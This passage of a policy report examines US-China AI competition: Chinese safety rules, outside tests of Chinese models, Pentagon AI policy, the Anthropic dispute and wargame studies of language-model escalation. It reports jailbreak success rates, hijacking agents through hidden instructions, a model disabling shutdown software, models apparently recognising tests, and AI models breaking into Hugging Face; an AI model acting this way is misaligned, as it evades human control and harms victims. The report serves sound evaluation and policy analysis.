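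Chinese rules have mostly applied to public online services inside the country. Actualno reports that companies treated the open-weight models they put on international sites as research tools. A developer could therefore comply with the rules in China and still publish a model with weak safeguards for anyone in the world to download.

| Measure | Main concern | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and testing of models | Online information, including political content | Compulsory |
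| Rules on content labels and companion chatbots | Deception and harm to users, especially children | Compulsory |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2025 and 2026 versions | Many risks, including loss of control | Guidance |
| State-backed AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, February 2026 | Expanded to include severe risks from frontier models | Companies register by invitation |
| Commerce ministry's export proposal, October 2026 | Hacking tools and "world-leading" models sent abroad | Draft |

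The AI Safety Governance Framework comes from TC260, a national standards committee. The 2025 version matched each risk with technical countermeasures and called for a national system of safety assessment. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in that version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The September 2026 version warned that the most powerful models may get around their safeguards and resist being shut down. That month, China's AI regulator drew attention to biological risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

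These warnings have not yet become binding duties. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that has been in no hurry to legislate and keeps its influence by updating the framework each year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law promised better monitoring of AI risks but put no new obligations on developers. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, one major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

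China's compulsory AI rules deal mainly with content and consumer protection, and its documents on loss of control and weapons are mostly advisory. Binding standards on severe risks could follow. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in 2026, and its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called at its first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*).

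A CAISI test of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, is consistent with those priorities. The model was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot could apparently build strong controls where the state demanded them, and had less reason to elsewhere.

### What outside testers found

In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It asked them for phishing messages, malicious software and similar help, using published jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The DeepSeek models complied in 95% to 100% of tests and the American models in 5% to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

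CAISI has a stake in the rivalry. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The design of its tests can also favour American companies. When CAISI tested the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it ran the Chinese models on its own servers from the published weights but reached the American models through their makers' services, with the usual filters on. The results realistically show what a criminal could get from each model, but they don't reliably show how carefully each company trained it.

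Other groups have found similar weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, so CAISI's stake is unlikely to explain its results. In *Security Stress Test*, a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every area they tried, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. One jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged. Not every Chinese company's safeguards are this weak. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Neo Research found that a three-year-old trick worked on the same DeepSeek model but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

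Some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were good. Testers hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to try to hijack the model while it worked as an agent. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded, although the American models held out longer against attacks that CAISI designed specially. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to build a working attack when the request gave no criminal purpose. Z.ai had published no results of its own on safeguards or hijacking. UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from trying to build attacks either.

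Chinese testers have looked more closely at loss of control. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). It seemed to be trying to finish its task. When Fangcun added a sentence explicitly telling it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%, but users will not always think to add that instruction. The model also often appeared to recognise that it was in a test, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

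Fangcun said it received no money, computing resources or special access from DeepSeek. As a Chinese group criticising a leading Chinese company, it also has little to gain from the rivalry, so its findings are among the most useful available.

### Does a shortage of chips squeeze safety research?

Developers with fewer chips more often have to choose between running a safety experiment and working on their next model. The monitoring that OpenAI added after the attack on Hugging Face increases its compute needs by about 20%, which would be a heavier burden for Z.ai or DeepSeek. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' AGI model, a firm that loses resources may cut its safety work first. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese industry that is adapting to compute constraints in almost everything it does, so it is plausible that these constraints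 also limit safety work.

There is little direct evidence of how export controls affect safety work in China, because Chinese companies do not seem to publish how much compute or how many staff they devote to it. Money may be as serious a limit as chips. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI. Sheehan says that frontier safety research is a newer field in China, so it would probably be smaller there even without export controls.

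Scarce compute also explains little of what the outside testers found. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek face the same export controls, yet the three-year-old trick worked only on DeepSeek's model. Publishing existing results on refusals takes almost no compute. A compute shortage better explains the lack of research that requires extra training, such as comparing versions of a model with and without a precaution, though Moonshot did make that comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

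### Why companies give their models away

Open release helps Chinese companies compete despite the chip shortage. Foreign users can run a downloaded model on their own machines, so the developer needs fewer chips to serve them. Open release also makes little-known companies famous. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* points out that open releases put Chinese technology into workflows around the world while American companies kept even their older models closed. The government also benefits, because open models spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

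The companies also lose revenue by releasing models openly, and they do not all agree it is worth it. Moonshot's technicians told a visitor in May 2026 that the research team favoured open release, while the marketing team wanted the higher income from closed models (The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*).

Competition affects the safety of Chinese AI most clearly through open release, because developers cannot correct or recall copies of a model once they are released. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Open release also helps defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company asked American models for help investigating the attack, but they refused, so it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

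In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping supported open release, telling his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity", but he also warned about AI's advance, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The companies now seem to be looking for a compromise. TechNode reported that Alibaba kept its flagship Qwen model closed but released a smaller one, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December. Such a compromise would keep many of the users while limiting what a hacker could download.

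### Does American pressure weaken Chinese advocates of guardrails?

The best-known evidence is a complaint reported by Transformer. During the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Samm Sacks of New America heard a Chinese participant say that the opening line of the US AI Action Plan made it very hard to argue for guardrails. The complaint is plausible, because an official who proposes a burdensome test can expect colleagues to ask why China should slow down when the US has announced that it will not.

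But this is one person's remark, reported secondhand, and other events at the same conference suggest that the advocates still had influence. The conference held its first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The organisers also published a governance plan with detailed safety proposals, although, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, it was unclear how anyone would carry them out.

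Advocates of guardrails have gained influence since then. China has published two versions of its safety framework and set up the working group on standards, and several companies have limited their models' hacking abilities. American pressure has evidently not stopped this work, but may have slowed it or kept it voluntary.

### Does the state's wish for control make China more careful?

Some people argue that China will be more cautious than the United States because the Communist Party does not tolerate technology it cannot control. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, has argued that China takes AI safety seriously. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* lists mandatory pre-release testing among the subjects he discussed. The Chinese state can act quickly against a company, and its officials do not have to persuade a hostile legislature.

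The recent cuts to hacking abilities look like an example. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed to restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). They include AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Moonshot announced its filtered model about a week later, and Tencent released Hy4 in early November. But Moonshot had to remove the hacking material before training the model, so it must have decided to remove it before the proposal appeared, perhaps after a hint from officials. Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.3 in August. The companies may have been responding to the summer's attacks by American models as much as to their own government.

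Beijing also allowed the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Outside testers found that two of these models would help build cyberattacks. The new proposal may do little to change this. Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that it provides for automatic approval of open-source technologies, and think people have overreacted to it.

The Chinese government's desire for control has so far produced strict rules on political content but much weaker ones on severe risks. That could change quickly if Chinese leaders see an uncontrollable model as a threat to their power, and the latest version of the safety framework suggests that some officials already do. But a government that wants control may also want to keep dangerous models for its own use. Charles Li of TeamT5, a group that tracks cyber activity in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly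 sees its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets. An export ban would keep those abilities from foreigners without requiring anyone in China to give them up.

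## Does military competition weaken testing and human control?

In an AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He did not define "alignment", but if he meant what AI researchers mean by it, he was telling the armed forces to accept some unintended behaviour from AI systems for the sake of speed.

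The strategy and the Pentagon's staffing figures are good evidence that the US military now puts speed ahead of oversight. There is much less public evidence about whether US weapons have become less safe, and almost none about whether Chinese weapons have. Competition with China is one reason for the haste, but other wars and Washington politics also explain much of it.

### A board that waives rules

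Hegseth's memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, along with slow hiring, slow contracting and security approvals for software. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Federal law requires realistic operational tests before a major weapons programme goes into full production, so the board cannot waive those. But much of what the Pentagon requires of AI is only department policy, which the board can waive.

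Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, supervises the board. Since August 2025 he has also been in charge of the Chief Digital and AI Office, which is responsible for the safe use of AI across the department and used to report to the deputy secretary. He therefore supervises both the people who write the safeguards and the board that can waive them. The board does not seem to publish its waivers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has removed pointless paperwork or useful tests.

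Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models running on military networks within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The deadline doesn't limit how long a company can test a model before release, but the military must fit its own tests, on secret data and on tasks that ordinary customers don't have, into those 30 days unless the supplier shares the model early. OpenAI underestimated one of its models before the attack on Hugging Face, and a military customer will usually know a model less well than its developer. Frequent updates make testing harder, because a good result for one version may not hold for the next.

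The memo starts seven "pace-setting projects", with first demonstrations due within six months. One of them, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). A third, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

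The Chief Digital and AI Office ranks these and other projects by speed and impact and reports on them every month. Hegseth ordered it to measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use the AI and how much it helps with missions. Future funding depends mainly on the last two. He did not order it to measure accidents or unintended behaviour, so a manager who stops a project for two months to repair a fault may, for some time, look worse in the monthly reports than one who misses the fault.

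Hegseth wants small teams to give software to users and collect their comments within days. That is a sensible way to test a program that drafts memos, but a poor way to find out whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes Hegseth's AI memo and two others of the same date as a single agenda for working at wartime speed. The AI memo applies that speed to both office software and weapons.

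### The rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often read it that way. A commander can also exercise judgement by deciding where and when to launch a weapon and what kinds of target it may attack, and the weapon can then select the individual targets.

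The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires testing and review but does not ban these weapons. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. Senior officials must review most weapons that would choose and attack human targets on their own, before development begins and again before the weapon enters service. Some defensive systems are exempt from these reviews, such as those that shoot down missiles approaching a ship while a person supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

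The Pentagon said in May 2026 that the directive needed updating, and there are good reasons to do so. The 2023 version came before AI agents were much use, and senior officials can hardly review thousands of cheap drones one model at a time if the software changes every few weeks. An update could require automatic retesting after each change, which would be stricter in practice than the present rule. It could also drop one of the two reviews. Hegseth's memo suggests a looser rule, since he ordered the department to bring all its existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. The reviews are required by policy, not law, so the Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive them even without an update, although the memo does not mention the directive.

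The Pentagon has asked Congress to raise its budget for autonomous warfare from $225 million to $55 billion, about 240 times as much. Congress may not approve that much, but even a tenth of the request would be about 24 times the old budget. The number of people who can test and review such weapons would have to grow very quickly to keep up.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer. Former defence officials told The Intercept that his plans invited waste, fraud and abuse, according to a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, though that complaint is more about money than safety. A single command could improve testing by setting common standards and making one officer accountable for them. But its officers' careers will depend on fielding autonomous weapons, so it would be unwise to let them be the only judges of whether a weapon is ready.

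### What the auditors found in ten projects

The best public evidence on this question is *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It examines how the Pentagon applies "Responsible AI", a set of principles from 2020 and 2021 that include testing, oversight and monitoring of systems in use. In 2022 the Pentagon turned the principles into a plan with 64 lines of work. It had adopted the principles partly to get AI into use faster, on the theory that soldiers would be quicker to use systems they trusted.

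GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a public radio report, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describe the main results.

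| Subject | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Had the project's office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no | June to August 2025 |
| Were the project's requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said they were not | June to August 2025 |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know | June to August 2025 |
| Posts filled in the Responsible AI Division | 3 of 10 | February 2026 |
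| Unfinished lines of work in the 2022 plan | 29 of 64 | April 2026 |

The six projects with identified risks are not necessarily more worrying than the others, because safety reviews are meant to find risks and nearly every new weapon has some. The four offices that had found none may have simple, harmless projects, or they may not have looked carefully. The answers about requirements and monitoring are easier to interpret, because developers are unlikely to add safeguards that nobody required, and an unmonitored system can keep making the same mistake.

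Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026 and probably had more. GAO did not pick the ten at random, and it warned against generalising from them. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 12% and 74%. The survey shows that these gaps exist in several projects and in different parts of the armed forces, but not how common they are or whether they harmed anyone. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their offices may have had time to fix the gaps.

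The survey's timing matters even more than its sample size, because it closed five months before the memo in which Hegseth told the department to accept imperfect alignment. Repeating the survey in 2027 would be a fair test of whether the memo made things worse.

The staffing figure counts every post, so it does not have the same statistical problem. Seven of the ten posts in the division that manages Responsible AI for the department were empty, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill them during a reorganisation. The Pentagon's Responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said they had run into problems that the council could have helped with. The council stopped meeting before Trump returned to office, so some of the neglect predates his administration.

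Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) cites two practical complaints from the survey. The Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much of the most dangerous work presumably happens. The Air Force said the data and algorithms behind suppliers' models were not transparent. A tester who doesn't know what data a model was trained on has to guess where it might fail, and more staff would not solve that problem.

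GAO also found that nine of the ten bodies had set up oversight groups or started to. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. But the principles have no legal force. Czyz pointed out that they come from a memo rather than a department instruction, so projects can ignore them without breaking a rule. In September, three Democratic senators wrote to the government that they feared it was putting faster adoption ahead of "effective governance", according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

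### What is known about the PLA

China has no public equivalent of GAO, so nobody can make the same count for the PLA. The best substitute is the PLA's procurement requests. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied thousands of them and found that the PLA wanted many AI systems developed quickly.

This suggests that Chinese officers are also in a hurry, and a supplier with a tight deadline has less time for tests. It does not show that the tests were inadequate, because some of the requests may be for modest changes to existing software, which a company can deliver quickly and safely. The requests are also evidence of what the PLA wants, not of what it received, and the PLA is unlikely to publish its most sensitive plans. Pentagon planners who read these requests as a list of working Chinese weapons would overestimate their rival, and overestimates can make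 a race worse.

Chinese diplomats have said for years that weapons should remain under human control. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on conventional weapons, China named five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon:

- it is lethal;
- it works without human control during the whole task;
- nobody can stop it after launch;
- it kills indiscriminately;
- it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

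A weapon with all five traits in China's description of unacceptable weapons would be useless to almost any army, because its own side could not recall it or predict what it would attack. A drone that chooses its own targets but has a working stop command would not fit that description. China's paper says that acceptable weapons can have a high degree of autonomy as long as people can suspend them at any time. That condition offers some protection, although jamming could cut the link that carries the order to stop.

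The American and Chinese positions are therefore closer than the rhetoric suggests. Both governments promise human control or judgement, neither requires a person to approve each shot, and both allow the weapons they are building. Trump and Xi have also reached an understanding on human control. The United States has published more about how it reviews weapons, which makes its failures easier to find. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of risky technology is another reason to want the same information from China, because a country that is behind may not show restraint when the two sides are very hostile.

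### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Safeguards on military AI can also come from the supplier. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under special terms for government users, and in July it signed a $200 million contract with the company. In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

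Hegseth's January memo turned the demand into general policy, giving officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. No American law bans autonomous weapons, so for those weapons the clause mostly replaces a limit in the supplier's terms with limits in the Pentagon's own directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

Amodei refused to give up the two restrictions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the restrictions covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. In early March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their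 work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two cases have gone in opposite directions. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one of the designations. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Lin called it "unlawful retaliation" and did not think Anthropic's products were a meaningful threat to national security. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that the Pentagon could not, however, use powers outside the contract to punish a company for refusing its terms and criticising it in public.

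In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The law concerns the risk that somebody will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean something close to "operate" or "control", so a limit a company builds into its model can count as a risk even if the company means no harm. Anthropic objects that this reading could cover almost any government contractor.

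On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

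Michael repeated on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms prohibited weapons development and battle management, and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he is right, the terms prohibit much more than the two exceptions in Anthropic's account. The two sides may be describing different versions of the contract.

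Michael has a reasonable point about who should decide, since voters can remove a government but not Amodei. An army also cannot rely on a tool that might refuse an order in the middle of an operation. But the Pentagon could address that worry by buying from another company, which Lin's ruling allowed. Its claim of urgent danger is also hard to reconcile with its continued use of Claude to support American operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed.

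The dispute may affect testing and human control mainly through its influence on other suppliers. Amodei's claim that the models would fail at a certain job was technical, and the Pentagon could have answered it with tests. Instead, it made an example of the company, which gives an engineer at another supplier who has the same doubt a reason to keep quiet. There is no good evidence yet of how many engineers have kept quiet. The dispute also shows that the limits could survive the first year of pressure at a company willing to lose the Pentagon's business.

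### Don't armies want weapons that work?

Armies have their own strong reasons to test weapons. A targeting system that mistakes friendly vehicles for the enemy's can kill the army's own soldiers, and a drone that fails under jamming is a waste of money. Owen Daniels, of the same Georgetown centre, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". On this view, competition with the PLA should make American weapons more reliable, because badly tested ones would help China.

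The race models mostly rest on the assumption that safety work slows development, which may be wrong for weapons testing. In an earlier report on weapons in general, GAO compared the Pentagon with companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers from the start, test repeatedly on digital copies of the product and ask users for their opinions throughout. GAO concluded that these methods would speed up weapons buying, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. Like GAO, Hegseth favors quick feedback from users in his memo, but he treats testing itself as an obstacle, while GAO wants more of it and earlier.

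Slow adoption has dangers too. A crew facing fifty incoming drones may not have time to approve each shot, and a rule that forced them to try would lead to deaths. A good target-recognition system could also spare civilians whom a tired analyst would have misidentified. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* reports Michael's argument that the Pentagon has used too little AI for years. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* says the Pentagon now treats delay as a strategic risk in itself. It is right to do so, because a two-year review that leaves an old, worse weapon in service has not made anyone safer.

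Armies want weapons that work, but this does not lead them to catch every kind of failure. Commanders need a weapon to hit its target, so they quickly notice when it misses. They have less reason to notice when it hits the wrong people in a place where nobody checks afterwards. Some faults also stay hidden until a major war, because an enemy will save its best tricks until then. By that time, the officer who approved the weapon may have retired. A fault that sets off a false alarm could also help start a war.

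People also come to trust a system too much when it usually works. An operator who has seen 200 correct recommendations will probably approve the next one without much thought, so a human can be formally in control but contribute very little. Daniels wants soldiers to learn a system's limits and when not to let it make a decision. That takes training and thorough testing, and leaving a post in the Responsible AI Division empty doesn't help with either. The Pentagon has a real incentive to build reliable weapons, but it has been weakening the offices and habits it needs to act on that incentive.

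### China, Ukraine, Iran and Washington

Hegseth's memo calls military AI a "race" and an "arms race" and mentions America's adversaries, but it never names China. The clearest link to China is an earlier programme, Replicator, which the Biden administration started in August 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The administration openly presented it as an answer to the PLA's advantage in numbers. No other rival could justify a request for $55 billion. A war over Taiwan would involve long distances, heavy jamming and large losses, which favour cheap machines that can act alone.

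Much of the interest in drones comes from the war in Ukraine, and the Pentagon would have drawn the same lessons from that war even if China had no AI industry. Both sides jam the radio link between drone and pilot, so a drone that can finish its attack without the link is more useful. Each side also changes its equipment within weeks, so an army that took two years to approve a change would always be fighting with obsolete machines.

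The war with Iran cannot have caused the January memo, because it began later, but it did raise the pressure afterwards. The administration punished Anthropic just before the war began, when a supplier that set conditions must have been especially unwelcome.

Domestic politics visibly influenced the policy. In the passage that redefines "Responsible AI", Hegseth attacks diversity programmes and "utopian idealism", which have little to do with the PLA or weapon reliability. Lin found that the Pentagon wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic. The 30-day deadline follows the release schedule of American companies, which mainly compete with each other.

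Some of the people advising the Pentagon also stand to gain if it moves quickly. On the day he announced the new command, Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a study of future military technology. Its leaders are Elon Musk, the former politician Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. The Pentagon planned to put Grok, the model from Musk's AI company, on its networks. Three watchdog groups have sued over the project's secrecy. On 23 November, a judge described its activities as "entirely opaque" and ordered everyone involved to keep their records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The lawsuit continues, and the organisation that runs the study says participants get no advantage in winning contracts.

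The causes of the haste can't be measured separately, but they seem to have had different effects. Competition with China probably explains most of the spending and the kind of war the Pentagon is preparing for. It is a poor explanation for the treatment of Anthropic or for the empty oversight posts, which would cost almost nothing to fill compared with a $55 billion request. Better relations with Beijing might therefore shrink the budget for autonomous weapons but leave the testing rules as weak as they are now. Congress could strengthen those rules whether or not relations improve, for instance by writing the two reviews in Directive 3000.09 into law so that the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them.

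## Could competition over AI lead to a crisis or a war?

Competition over AI could lead to a war that neither government wants if AI systems that act fast and give bad advice escalate a small incident. One government could also attack deliberately because it expects the other's AI to leave it helpless later. An accidental war looks like the nearer danger because it requires only the kinds of military AI that both countries already want, while a deliberate attack would mean risking nuclear war over a system that does not exist yet.

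### Escalation by accident

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave people less time to think in a crisis. Suppose that two air defence networks each respond to the other's jamming with jamming that is 20% stronger. After ten responses, the jamming is about six times as strong as at the start. If officers take an hour over each response, they have ten hours to notice the pattern and call the other side, but if software responds within a second, they have at most ten seconds, which is too short to use a hotline.

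Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will control any use of nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that could partly automate a launch, and a weaker state that is losing ground might want something similar.

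A leader who makes the final decision may still rely on AI to summarize intelligence or list options. The AI's advice could be wrong, or an enemy could have manipulated the system. A secret cyberattack could also leave a country's forces weaker than its leaders know. A rival's AI capabilities are harder to assess than its missiles or planes, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win.

AI might also make some crises safer. Rendall and colleagues accept that it could help monitor arms agreements, and that it might be less prone than people to the emotions that distort decisions. Researchers can test, at least in games, whether current models show such restraint.

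### Language models as national leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with models that are now long out of date. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional nations, which dealt with each other for 14 turns. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored every action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

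All five models escalated to some degree, often in sudden jumps, and built up their armed forces even when the game began without a conflict. In that neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and nuclear strikes made up 0.21% of its actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose a nuclear strike in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose one about 7% of the time, so safety training evidently makes a large difference. Most of the increases in score over a whole game were not statistically significant, and Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept.

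*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a harsher game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns, with one model leading each of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was an accident.

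Tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war.

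GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models, but in games with a deadline it escalated sharply and won 75%. A military that tested such a model only without a deadline could easily misjudge how it would act under one.

Payne's rules partly explain the nuclear figures. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so making concessions moved a model towards defeat. Deaths did not affect the score. Even under these rules, when GPT-5.2 played against itself in an alliance crisis, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

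Jensen and colleagues asked eight models what a real country should do in 76 crisis scenarios written by experts. The models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but the share recommending nuclear threats ranged from 8% to 22% across models. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek and GLM chose the nuclear options most often of all eight and ERNIE chose them least, so a model's country of origin explains little of the difference.

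Jensen's figure of under 2% and Payne's 95% are closer than they look, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. An average game in Payne's study had about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rules and deadlines probably account for much of the remaining difference.

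The more practical worry is inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks a model only once therefore cannot know how different another answer would have been. The models also recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, although some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

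These three studies don't show that AI advisers are more dangerous than human ones. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', although they cite a US-China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The models in all three studies are also older than today's best, and a military would use its own system with different instructions, data and people.

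### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

A deliberate attack would have a different cause, which political scientists call a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it will be generous later, so its rival may prefer to fight before becoming too weak to do so.

Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war today, and because both sides know this, a peaceful division gives A 60. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, so A expects only 60 − 10 = 50 from attacking and prefers peace. But suppose B is about to make a breakthrough in AI that will cut A's chance of winning to 20% and its peaceful share to 20. A now expects more from attacking (50) than from waiting (20).

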